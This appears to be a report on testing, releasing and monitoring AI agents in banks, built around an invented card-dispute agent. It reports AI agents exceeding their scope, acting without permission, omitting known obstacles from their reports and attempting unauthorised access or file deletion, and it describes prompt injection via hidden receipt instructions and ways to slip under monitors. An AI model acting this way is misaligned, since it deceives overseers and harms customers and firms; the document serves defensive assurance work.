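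Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra completed complex tasks more successfully and was less likely to stop before finishing. But it could also carry on without asking the user's permission and turn to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. An acceptance test that counted finished tasks would have favoured the model.

The 2025 decision relied on general scores and users' approval, while the 2026 decision relied on tests that compared specific behaviour with the previous model's. Such tests are a better basis for approving an agent, but the quality of these ones is harder to judge. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal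 didn't identify them. OpenAI may also have been more cautious because it was under heavy scrutiny after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

It is also unclear what results OpenAI requires before it releases a model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been far more honest in its reporting than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't check without GPT-6.1's results.

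A bank shouldn't treat a developer's decision to release a model as approval for the bank's own agent. OpenAI and AISI got very different results when they tested whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's simulations the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it considered the action harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

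### One process or two

Supporters of a single process can argue that keeping one record per change lets an investigator find out which version of the agent was approved, by whom and when. The process already includes separation of duties. A second committee would add forms and meetings, and DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that responding to problems with more process tends to make them worse. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* adds that traditional change paperwork was meant for large, rare changes, and that small steps help contain risk.

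Supporters of a separate AI review doubt that an ordinary board has the time or knowledge to judge an agent. The firms in the FCA's sample averaged about 12 major changes each per working day. A board with that workload can't study hundreds of test transcripts, and it usually asks about outages. Specialists can ask how the agent responds to a hostile attachment and whether it stays within its task.

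Suppose the bank's AI committee tests the card-dispute agent on a new model. During the tests, the project team rewrites the refund instructions. The change advisory board then approves the new model with the new instructions and correctly records that the AI committee has passed the model. Both bodies have done their jobs, but nobody has tested the agent that goes live. This example supports the argument for a single record.

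The argument for small changes is weaker, because even a one-line edit can do harm, as Anthropic's limit on reply length did. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the model's sycophancy. A colleague who reviews a small change can satisfy separation of duties without being able to predict what the change will do.

Because rollback can't recover refunds, the bank also has to keep the consequences of a bad change small. If the new version handled 20 cases a day with a £20 limit on each, it could pay out at most £400 a day, compared with £400,000 at full scale.

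A separate review has its own weaknesses. Reviewers may examine the agent once and never see later edits. They may be able to advise but not to refuse approval. If the review is slow, teams will be tempted to avoid it by describing their agents as ordinary automation. A small hospital may not have enough specialists to form a committee.

The best arrangement is probably one process that includes a specialist check. The agent would have a single change record. The board could not approve a new agent, or a change that gives it more authority, until a named specialist had signed off the tests of that exact configuration. The specialist should not have built the agent or be responsible for its launch, and a small organisation could hire one from outside. Routine wording edits would go through automated tests without waiting for the specialist or the board. This fits the DORA team's advice to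 identify high-risk changes early and give them more scrutiny.

The board would still decide when to release the agent and whether the bank could support it. If the board wanted to release it against the specialist's advice, the decision should pass to the senior manager who answers to the regulator for the agent, and the record should include the objection and the manager's reasons. Nobody appears to have compared this arrangement with two separate reviews, so the case for it rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives. The arrangement also depends on the specialist having enough time to object before the bank announces a launch date.

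## Tests and evidence to require before release

A specialist can only sign off tests that somebody has run, and many teams still rely on people reading the agent's output. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 case studies, found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

A ten-step limit would do little to restrain the card-dispute agent, which can read an email, open the receipt, look up the transaction, check the refund rules, pay the refund and reply in six steps. Human evaluation is too slow to find rare failures. At two minutes a case, a reviewer would need 100 hours to read 3,000 cases. The reviewer could also miss a failure, because a polite, correct reply wouldn't reveal that the agent had opened a relative's account.

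### What regulated firms test now

The little that regulators have published is mostly about customers' experience. In one of the FCA's examples of good practice, described in National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, a firm used AI to refine its replies to complaints. The firm tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who considered it clearer. Other firms launched automated customer journeys without enough testing, according to The Paypers. Even the good example shows only that customers understood the output, so a bank couldn't learn from such a test how an agent handles a hostile attachment.

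Some firms run an agent in shadow mode, where it works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a Vietnamese bank that did this with an agent for money-laundering checks. The agent processed 27 new customers' cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulated test then exposed the cause, a badly configured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Shadow mode uses real data, but a few dozen ordinary cases can easily contain no attacks.

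In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, firms try out AI services in real-world conditions with the regulator's oversight (Towers, 2026). The technical partner is Advai, which specialises in automated AI tests. The first group of seven firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight more, including Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026, and their uses include agentic payments (FCA, 2026).

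This programme could produce the best public evidence on how UK firms test agents before release, but the FCA hasn't published results yet. Testing was due to finish by the end of 2026, with an evaluation report due in the first quarter of 2027. The October examples of good and poor practice draw partly on the programme, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), but they are short, illustrative case studies. Participants applied to take part, so they may be better prepared than most firms.

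*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that the US NIST AI Risk Management Framework contains no metric, threshold or benchmark, so a bank can comply with it without knowing how reliable its agent is. NIST has made security evaluations a priority in its newer work on agent standards.

### The steps of a release gate

A bank could add the following gate to its standard release process, between the impact assessment and the board's decision. Some evidence on agent behaviour supports each step, but no regulated firm appears to have published results from the whole sequence.

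1. **State what the agent may do and must never do.** Each forbidden outcome has to be something a tester can observe. Nobody can test "handle data responsibly", but a program can check whether an email contains another customer's account number.
2. **Map who could influence its inputs.** Staff trace every piece of text the model reads back to whoever can write it. That includes merchants, who may choose the short description that appears beside a payment. A dishonest merchant could put an instruction in the bank's own transaction records.
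3. **Test each forbidden outcome in a realistic copy of the system.** The copy should use the same agent configuration as the live system, with fictitious customers and payments that go nowhere. Some lookups should fail or refuse access, and some cases should give the agent a reason to exceed its task.
4. **Have people independent of the builders attack it.** They should know how the agent works and be free to change their attacks after each refusal. Published attacks alone can give a falsely low success rate.
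5. **Repeat the runs.** To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, the bank needs about three divided by that rate in clean, independent runs.
6. **Compare the results with thresholds based on severity.** The bank has to write these down before testing, as the EU's draft Annex 22 would require of medicine makers.
7. **Record what remains unknown.** The change record should list the attacks, languages and kinds of customer that nobody tested, and the changes that would make the results out of date.

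If an agent fails at the third or fourth step, the bank should decide what authority to give it, as well as fix the fault. For example, if testers can make the agent pay invalid claims, the bank might still release it to prepare refunds for staff to approve.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles*, a September 2026 working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, offers a detailed format for the first and last steps of the gate. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, is a former head of the OCC. Under this format, a bank would make one testable claim about each deployed agent, that it works reliably with a given amount of autonomy, in a given setting, for given actions and under given controls.

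| Part of the claim | What the bank specifies | A possible entry for the card-dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One of five tiers, from T0 (suggests only) to T4 (acts without approval at the time) | T4 |
| Setting | The use, data, customers and jurisdiction | Card disputes from UK retail customers, in English |
| Actions | Permitted and prohibited actions, chosen from 12 classes | May read transactions, email the customer and refund the original card; may not change account details |
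| Controls | The limits around the agent, and whether each one is really in place | £200 refund limit, access to one customer's records at a time, a log of every tool call |

The 12 classes of action range from reading data to creating other agents, and most are graded by how hard the action is to undo. Refunds would probably count as moving funds, which the draft grades as irreversible. Customer emails would probably count as hard to reverse. A change advisory board would learn far more from these classes than from a "medium" risk rating.

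Each entry suggests a test that the agent could fail. The claim about actions is false if the agent's login allows account changes, even if the bank's policy forbids them. For an agent in tier T2, where a person approves every material action, the approval records must also show that people really review the proposals. If staff accept everything within seconds, the agent belongs in T3, where it acts by itself and asks for help only when it is uncertain or encounters a defined hazard.

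The bank also sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet regardless of its average score. In one example from the draft, an agent that investigates possible money laundering is allowed to recommend what to do with a case but not to close it. It would fail a floor if it tried even once to contact the customer. The profile would expire after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls materially changed.

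The evidence behind a profile has three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor tests it. The profile's overall level is the lowest level among its parts. If an assessor has tested the controls but the bank has only asserted the autonomy tier, the whole profile is Level 1. The bank also marks each entry as measured, taken from settings, taken from documents, vouched for by a named owner, or missing, so a board can see which entries rest only on someone's assurance.

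The proposal does not fully cover security. Its test plan includes hidden instructions in outside material, but it leaves other frameworks to determine whether cybersecurity is adequate. Its action classes also exclude data leaks caused by security weaknesses. A separate rating for sensitive data partly makes up for this, but a bank that relied only on the action classes could underrate the risk of an agent that can read every customer's transactions. The bank would need to add its own minimum standards for leaks and successful attacks.

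Nobody has yet shown that profiles predict incidents. The first planned trial would only test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. Later phases would measure the effort required and whether the tests find problems the bank didn't expect, such as a documented control that nobody switched on. The draft provides for stopping if profiles are expensive or don't help anyone make decisions. It leaves open how many times a bank should repeat a test, so it can't settle the fifth step of the gate.

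### Simulation and trust certificates

Tuan and Sanyal address the separate problem of writing enough relevant tests without relying on somebody to think of each one. They start from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's rules, roles and measures that software can read. For every rule, a language model writes at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and at least one in which it should detect a violation. For a US rule on reporting cash transactions above $10,000, the model would add cases just above and below that amount. It also writes attacks on each action the agent may take.

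The agent's test results go into a signed trust certificate tied to the exact versions of the code, model and ontology. Changing any of these invalidates the certificate, which would prevent a team from testing one configuration and releasing another. An agent that passes at least 95% of its tests is approved. Between 80% and 95%, a senior person has to decide, and below 80% the software blocks the release.

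The pilot compared four ways of generating tests for US fintech, insurance and healthcare and for Vietnamese banking and insurance. Each method produced three sets of 30 tests for each of the five settings, or 1,800 tests in all. Another language model judged how many of 125 legal requirements the tests covered. The pilot also checked whether the tests would find 25 faults planted in agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold.

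| What the test-writing model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected when the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented users combined with types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Text extracts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than the invented users did, and this result held when Tuan and Sanyal generated the tests with two other models. The ontology's lead over the other two methods could be due to chance. A bank might therefore do about as well by giving a model relevant extracts from its rules, which takes much less work than building an ontology.

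The pilot found no significant difference between the methods in fault detection, even though some had better coverage. Fault detection matters more for a release decision, because a test can mention the right rule and still fail to make a faulty agent break it. All four methods also covered around 90% of six categories of attack, but a single prompt-injection test is enough to cover that category, and it gives little evidence of how the agent would handle an attacker who adapts.

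The certificate is still mostly a design. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and the researchers haven't calibrated the thresholds against real incidents. They have only proposed the software that would block a release. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. One researcher designed both the ontology and the requirements used to judge it, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and judged the tests in the main experiment. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all of this and report their unfavourable results.

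A single pass mark, like any combined score, can hide poor results in one area behind good results in others. The floors in the reliability profile avoid this problem. A bank could generate ordinary tests from its rules and set a separate threshold for each forbidden outcome.

### The card-dispute agent goes through the gate

Suppose the bank forbids three outcomes. The agent must never email one customer another customer's data, pay an invalid claim because of an instruction hidden in a receipt, or refund a payment that the customer mentioned but didn't dispute. The agent and the test results below are invented.

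| Forbidden outcome | Test | Number of runs | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data in an email | Request other customers' records directly through the lookup tool; scan every email sent in the other tests | 500 direct requests | The tool refuses every request, and no email contains the data | Passed after a repair |
| Refund caused by a hidden instruction | Outside testers attack with invalid claims; staff repeat every successful attack | 1,000 attempts, then 300 repeats of each success | No attack works again when repeated | Failed |
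| Refund of an undisputed payment | Give the agent varied cases that each mention a second, undisputed payment | 3,000 different cases, once each | No failures | Passed |

The data leak is the most serious outcome, because the bank can't take back an email. Testing the agent alone would take about 300,000 runs without a leak to rule out a leak rate of 1 in 100,000. It is much easier to make the lookup tool refuse any request for a customer other than the one whose case is open. This is a fixed rule in ordinary code, so 500 varied requests are a reasonable check. The tool returns all 500 records in the first round, then refuses all 500 requests in the second, after the supplier changes it.

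For the email scan, the team gives every fictitious customer a name and account number that appear nowhere else, so a program can recognise them. The program would miss a leak the agent put in its own words, such as a remark that the customer's husband had already claimed, so staff should also read a sample of the emails.

In a week, the outside testers make 1,000 attempts to get invalid claims paid, and 12 (1.2%) succeed. Since a fraudster would reuse whichever receipt worked best, staff submit each of the 12 another 300 times. They also run the same claims 300 times without the hidden instruction, to distinguish payments caused by the attack from ordinary misjudgements.

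Eleven of the twelve receipts fail in all 300 repeats. The success rate of any one of them is therefore probably below 1%, so a fraudster who sent it 50 times a day would get at most about one £200 refund every two days. The twelfth works in 180 of its 300 repeats, so sending it 50 times a day would bring in about 30 refunds a day, worth up to £6,000. The agent rarely pays the same claim without the hidden instruction, so the instruction causes most of these refunds.

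The team sets a lower standard for wrongly refunding undisputed payments because nobody is trying to cause this error and the loss is at most £200. It accepts a failure rate of up to 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure to establish. If one live case in ten mentions a second payment, the agent would make one wrong refund every five days at that rate.

The bank could instead plan 4,750 runs and accept one failure, which gives about the same confidence. It has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If it ran 3,000 cases and added 1,750 only after seeing a failure, an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would have about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

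If the bank pooled its final results and applied Tuan and Sanyal's 95% pass mark, it would approve the agent. Excluding the comparison runs without hidden instructions, 192 of the 8,100 results are failures, a pass rate of 97.6%. With separate thresholds, the agent would fail because one attack works most of the time.

The board approves a version of the agent that reads cases, prepares refunds and drafts replies, but has no permission to pay refunds or send emails until a member of staff has approved the case. The change record includes the reason for this decision and a list of what the tests didn't cover, including disputes in other languages, emails from customers' own AI agents, and attacks that build up over several weeks. It also includes a note that nobody knows how often the agent recognised that it was in a test.

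Staff approval is now one of the controls, so the bank has to test it too. *Agent Reliability Profiles* describes a method in which the bank adds incorrect proposals to the queue, blocks them from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Reviewing 2,000 cases a day at two minutes each would take about 67 staff hours a day. The bank would lose much of the saving it wanted from the agent, and tired reviewers might start approving refunds without reading the receipts.

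The project team will therefore want to repair the agent and try again. The repaired version will need a new run of the undisputed-payment test and a fresh attack, because the twelfth receipt might work again if reworded.

### Cost, and what a small firm can ask for

No one seems to have published figures for the cost of a complete gate. Building the copy of the system and hiring outside testers would probably cost far more than computing time. The example needs about 11,200 agent runs, including the comparison runs. At the speed of Nubank's simulator, these would take less than 19 hours, even with the batches run one after another.

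The bank can reduce the cost of reviewing results by choosing outcomes that a program can check. In the undisputed-payment test, the program only has to check whether the second payment was refunded. The bank can also reuse the copy and its cases for re-tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles* expects Levels 1 and 2 to be inexpensive and independent assessment to cost more, but it doesn't measure these costs.

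A small insurer or hospital may not be able to afford its own attack team. It can ask the provider for:

- the exact agent configuration that the provider tested, and how it differs from the one on sale;
- the number of attacks, who wrote them, and whether they could adapt to the agent's refusals;
- the success rate of the best attack when repeated, as well as the average;
- results for each forbidden outcome, with the failures described;
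- the limits that the provider enforces in software, and proof that somebody independent has tried to break them;
- a test account where the customer can run its own cases.

A provider may refuse to describe successful attacks in detail, since the details could help attackers. It could still let an independent assessor examine them and share the conclusions. Small firms that use the same product could also share the cost of one assessment. If they all build their agents on one platform, an independent test of the platform's limits could count towards every firm's approval, but a fault that the test missed would affect all of them.

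The provider's evidence can reduce the testing a firm has to do, but the firm still needs its own tests because the provider doesn't know which records the firm's login can open. Even a small firm can request another customer's record through its own lookup tool and check whether the tool blocks the request. UK firms can also ask the FCA for support, which includes testing whether agent products meet regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

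A firm that can't run many tests can give the agent less to do. 300 clean runs can't rule out a 1% failure rate, but at 20 cases a day that rate would mean an average of one failure every five days. Firms in an FCA review of cyber defence limited their early use of AI in a similar way, starting with targeted deployments to test whether they were ready to expand (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). If the provider won't supply evidence about attacks and the firm can't test for them, the firm should keep the agent away from payments and from records the agent doesn't need.

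## Limits, monitoring and withdrawal after release

After the card-dispute agent failed its attack test, the board approved a version that only prepares refunds and replies for staff to approve. The bank can treat that version as one stage of a gradual release, in which the agent gains authority as evidence from real cases builds up.

### Releasing an agent in stages

A gradual release would normally start in shadow mode, where the refund tool would record each proposed payment without making it, while staff settled the same cases. At 2,000 cases a day, 20 days would give the bank 40,000 pairs of decisions, one by the agent and one by an employee. A program could pick out the pairs that differ, and staff could work out who was wrong. If the agent never proposed refunding an undisputed payment in those 40,000 cases, the upper bound on the rate of that failure, by the 3/n rule, would be about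 1 in 13,000 cases.

Shadow mode provides much weaker evidence about attacks, because a fraudster who hides an instruction in a receipt gets nothing back and so has no reason to refine the instruction. The agent also never sees how customers respond to its emails. It already reads real customers' data and sends it to the provider, so the bank needs its data protections in place before this stage.

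In the next stage, staff see the agent's proposals and decide whether to carry them out. The bank learns how often staff change a proposal, and why. But an employee who has read the agent's answer is no longer giving an independent opinion, so agreement is weaker evidence that the agent is right than it was in shadow mode. The bank could correct for this by having staff decide a small sample of cases without seeing the proposal.

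The agent then acts by itself on a small share of cases. The shares and limits below are invented, and they assume at most one refund per case. The last column shows how long the bank would need to collect 3,000 cases without a failure, enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

| Share of cases | Cases a day | Refund limit | Most it could pay out in a day | Days to collect 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
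| 1% | 20 | £20 | £400 | 150 |
| 10% | 200 | £50 | £10,000 | 15 |
| 50% | 1,000 | £100 | £100,000 | 3 |
| 100% | 2,000 | £200 | £400,000 | 1.5 |

Giving the agent a small share of cases keeps losses down but produces evidence slowly. The bank probably shouldn't wait 150 days at 1%, because shadow mode has already tested for ordinary mistakes. The 1% stage is more useful for finding problems that appear only when actions take effect, such as a refund tool that pays twice after a lost connection. One employee could read all 20 of each day's cases in about 40 minutes.

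Software should choose the cases at random from those the agent is meant to handle. If the team picks the simple ones, the results won't apply to the rest. The bank should also expect attacks to change as the limits rise, since a fraudster may ignore an agent that can pay out only £20 and come back when it can pay out £200. Extra reviewers would be most useful in the first weeks of each stage.

As with the release tests, the bank has to write down in advance what would let the agent move up a stage and what would send it back. One email containing another customer's data should be enough to send it back. A new model version should also return the agent to shadow mode for at least a few days, because the evidence so far was collected on the old configuration.

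### Limits on totals and on sequences

A runtime limit is a rule that software outside the model enforces by blocking, delaying or escalating an action while the agent is working. The £200 refund limit is one example, but it applies to each refund separately and doesn't stop the agent from issuing 2,000 of them. If the agent normally pays out £60,000 a day, a daily limit of £80,000 would cut the worst case from £400,000 to £80,000. The payment system could also hold every refund for 24 hours. Customers would wait a day longer, but the bank could cancel a bad batch before the money left.

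Neither limit takes account of what the agent did earlier in the case. Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that do. In simplified form, each rule is a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is the list of steps it has completed in the task, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that s would break the rule. Detecting the breach in the information-barrier case described earlier requires Σ, because neither agent's own steps reveal it.

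The same inputs must give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later. A language model therefore cannot be the rule itself. It can still check the agent's work, but in the scheme that check counts as another step in P.

One proposed rule against data leaks tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read during the task and applies when the agent tries to send something outside the organisation. Suppose the bank grades data from 0 to 10, with a list of transactions at 3 and a note about suspected money laundering at 9. An email to the customer would score 0.3 if the agent had read only the transactions and 0.9 if it had also read the note. The score doesn't depend on the email's content, so the rule could stop a tip-off that a filter for card numbers would let through.

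The software combines the scores of all the rules:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

It then lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent, for example by pausing it until a person approves. Suppose the bank lets actions pass below 0.5, blocks them above 0.95 and requires approval in between. It also has a rule against runaway tasks, whose score rises with each step and reaches 1 after 15. When the agent is ready to send a routine email reply, it has completed five steps, so this rule gives 0.33. The data rule gives 0.3. Neither score alone would hold up the reply, but together they give 0.53, so every routine reply would go to a member of staff.

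Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of rules can block actions that no single rule would block. They recommend running new rules in a flag-only mode first, where the software only records what it would have done. The formula for combining rules also treats them as independent, so it counts a problem twice if two rules react to it.

In theory, a bank could use the scores to set a risk budget, the number of rule-breaking tasks it will accept, and get as much work as possible from its agents within that budget. This would make the trade-off between violations and useful work explicit, since software that blocked everything would cause no violations but be useless. It would require that 70% of actions scored 0.7 really break the rule, and nobody has enough labelled records to check that. Kyvvu, the authors' company, treats the scores in its own product as signs of severity.

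The scheme also has practical limits:

- The software has to see each action before it happens. A provider that only gives the bank logs leaves it able to detect violations but not to prevent them. A bank should ask about this before it buys a finished agent.
- An agent that can write and run its own code might reach a system without passing through the rules. The card-dispute agent has no need to run code, so the bank can withhold that ability.
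- If the rule software fails, the bank has to choose between stopping its agents and letting them work unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the controls.
- An agent could keep every step below the threshold and still reach a forbidden result.

Nobody has measured how many violations the rules would stop. Like other fixed limits, they do nothing about sequences nobody thought of.

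A sequence rule could also address the hidden instruction that got through the bank's release test. The rule would require approval for any refund once the agent had read an attachment from an outsider. But nearly every disputed payment comes with an attachment, so staff would again have to approve almost every refund. The bank could apply the rule only to refunds above £50 and accept losses on smaller ones.

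### Controls tied to each case

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe runtime controls from a deployment in US consumer credit. Its agents carried out "know your customer" checks, which establish who an applicant is. Five controls apply to every case:

1. Every tool call, policy lookup, model request and decision carries the same case identifier.
2. The agent can use only the tools that its role and the workflow allow.
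3. Every decision that depends on a policy uses the version currently approved and in force.
4. The model receives only selected fields, with personal details removed, and never the original documents.
5. The institution can reconstruct the basis of the decision from the case identifier alone.

Before saving a decision, the software tries to rebuild the evidence for it. Recorded events are numbered in sequence, so a missing event leaves a gap. If the record is incomplete or breaks one of the controls, the case goes to a person. The organisation can then find out that it can't explain a decision before acting on it, rather than during a later audit, as usually happens.

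Guda and colleagues prove that the software marks a case as complete exactly when all five controls hold. The proof assumes that every tool call and model request passes through the controls, that the records contain the right fields and nobody can alter them, and that the individual checks are correct. It shows that the institution can reconstruct a decision, but not that the decision was right. If the card-dispute agent used a permitted tool to refund an undisputed payment, and the case was properly recorded, the software would still mark the case complete.

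The protection against prompt injection is partial too. Sending the model only a date, an amount and a merchant's name leaves an attacker much less room for injected text than sending a whole receipt, but an attacker can still put false text in a permitted field. Guda and colleagues suggest a later audit check that compares the recorded reasons for a decision with what the policy implies. This would catch a hidden instruction that made the agent pay a claim the policy excludes, but not one that made an invalid claim look valid. The bank would also struggle to restrict its agent's input as tightly, because the agent has to read customers' complaints in their own words.

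The institution had been handling about 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days. With the agents, roughly four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to staff and took up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before. These results are the authors' own account of a deployment whose records are confidential. Their published code implements the controls but runs on synthetic data and produced none of the production results. They did not compare the agents with similar ones working without the controls, so the results show that the controls are workable but give little evidence of how many failures they prevent.

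The most useful evidence from Guda and colleagues is a failure that the monitoring missed. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying it to them because the new policy was still awaiting sign-off. Internal audit found the problem. Guda and colleagues now suggest treating a new policy that awaits sign-off as a warning that the old one may be out of date, and sending the affected cases to staff.

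### When a person has to approve an action

Both schemes end by sending some cases to a person, so the bank has to decide which ones. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, addressed this in a final report on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively.

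The Financial Stability Board (FSB) strengthened this part of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) after the June draft. Both versions tie human oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable a use of AI is, according to the Greek news site Infocom. The FSB removed a guideline that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and added a warning that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

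The new wording is better advice for anyone designing approvals. A manager can usually rely on a new employee to stop and ask before doing something strange, but the bank can't assume an agent will, so software has to apply the trigger. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A trigger adequate at release may therefore need revising after a tool update.

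The final report also contains rare evidence from a regulated firm. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer that found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The case shows that an insurer can find such behaviour if it tests for it, but it is not an example of an approved agent causing harm. The FSB's practices are voluntary, so another insurer could release a similar agent without running that test.

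For the card-dispute agent, reasonable triggers for staff approval might be a refund above £50, a second refund to the same customer within a month, and any email written after the agent has read a restricted note. If these triggers apply to 10% of cases, staff would have 200 approvals a day, which would take under seven hours instead of the 67 hours needed to approve every case.

Approval has weaknesses that a better choice of triggers won't remove. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the agent may already have broken a rule before it asks, for example by opening a record it didn't need. An attacker can also lead the agent to the request through a series of harmless-looking steps. And a reviewer who gets pages of context and little time may simply click "approve". They argue that the important design decisions are when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what the approval permits. For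 a refund, the screen should show the original receipt beside the agent's summary, and the approval should cover only that amount, customer and case.

The bank can't tell from the approval rate whether people are approving by habit. If 99% of the agent's proposals are correct, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, and so will a careless reviewer who happens to reject 1%. The planted errors described earlier give a much better measure. If the bank plants 60 in a month and the reviewers approve 15, they are missing about a quarter of the errors (95% interval roughly 16% to 37%). At that rate, if the agent itself proposes ten wrong refunds a day, two or three will get through.

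The bank can also record how long each approval takes and whether the reviewer opened the receipt. A reviewer who approves a refund in four seconds without opening the receipt adds very little scrutiny. The bank should look at the workload before blaming the reviewer, since someone with 400 cases to clear by five o'clock has little choice but to rush.

### What to log and what to review

After release, the bank needs records good enough to show what the agent did. For each case, the log should contain:

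- the case identifier and the fingerprint of the agent configuration;
- every tool call, including refused ones, with what the agent sent and received;
- every document or message the model read, and where it came from;
- the score each runtime rule gave, and the version of the rule;
- who approved what, and what they saw.

The case identifier is easy to overlook. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, the tools already kept logs, but auditors couldn't match the entries to individual decisions. The institution had to change every tool to pass the identifier on, then retest each one. Requiring this when the tools were built would have taken much less work.

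These logs contain much of the data the bank is trying to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the basic record of actions and decisions available for audit, but letting only people investigating an incident read the contents of messages and documents.

A person or an automated monitor then has to review the logs. Suppose the agent takes a dangerous action in 0.1% of cases. At 2,000 cases a day, that is two such failures a day. If staff review 50 randomly chosen cases a day, which takes about 100 minutes, they will see an average of 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 failures a day. On average, they will find the first failure after about 20 days, by which time about 40 will have occurred.

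There is a 5% chance that reviewers will still not have found a failure after 60 days, by which time the agent will have failed about 120 times. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise half, the average wait doubles to 40 days.

The average number of failures before the first discovery doesn't depend on how rare the failure is. If N is the number of cases a day, n the number reviewed and p the failure rate, the average wait is 1/(np) days. The agent fails Np times a day, so the expected number of failures is:

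Np × 1/(np) = N/n = 2,000/50 = 40

A failure ten times rarer would take ten times longer to find, and about 40 would still have happened by then. The bank might accept 40 wrong refunds, which would cost it at most £8,000, but 40 emails containing other customers' transactions would be a serious breach. To reduce the average to four, staff would have to read 500 cases a day, which is nearly 17 hours' work.

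Targeted checks do much better for failures the bank can describe. A program can check all 2,000 cases for a refund of an undisputed payment, a request for another customer's record, or a payment made without looking up the transaction. Suppose these checks flag 100 cases a day, including 80% of the failures. Staff still review 50 cases, 40 from the flagged group and 10 chosen at random. They would find the first failure after about two days on average, by which time the agent would have failed about four times.

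The drawback is slower discovery of failures the checks don't cover. If a different kind of failure never triggers a flag, only the 10 random cases can reveal it. At the same 0.1% rate, finding it would take about 100 days, after 200 failures. It seems better to add the targeted reviews to the 50 random ones than to replace some of the random ones.

Watching totals is easy but can miss small changes. Suppose the agent normally approves 60% of its claims, or 1,200 a day. Chance alone would usually move that figure by about 22 either way, and real days would vary more. A jump to 1,300 would stand out, but the fraudster with the twelfth receipt from the release tests, who would get about 30 refunds a day worth £6,000, could easily go unnoticed. A check for many similar receipts in a short time would be more likely to catch this fraud.

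Attackers can also adapt to the checks. If every refund above £50 gets a review, a fraudster can claim £49. Checks based on the bank's rules can't detect when those rules are out of date, which may be why an auditor rather than the monitoring found the old identity policy. An agent's behaviour can also shift gradually without any one action looking unusual. Kaptein and colleagues suggest tracking the distribution of scores over many tasks to catch this, though they admit nobody has settled how large a shift should matter.

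APRA found few firms that monitored AI continuously, so even the simple version of this monitoring, with 50 random cases and a few automated checks, would put a bank ahead of many others.

### Withdrawing the agent

When monitoring finds a serious failure, ordinary rollback restores the previous version of the software. This stops the fault only if the new version introduced it. If the previous version has the same weakness, the attacks will continue. Either way, the bank still has to deal with the refunds and emails already sent.

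The bank should first revoke the agent's credentials in the payment, records and email systems. Closing the agent's program may not be enough, because another copy could still be running or another agent could be working through its queue. Revocation is quick if the agent has its own account. The bank should time it in a rehearsal, since some systems keep accepting an existing login until it expires. If cases arrive evenly through the day, each hour of delay lets through about 83 more cases, with possible losses of nearly £17,000.

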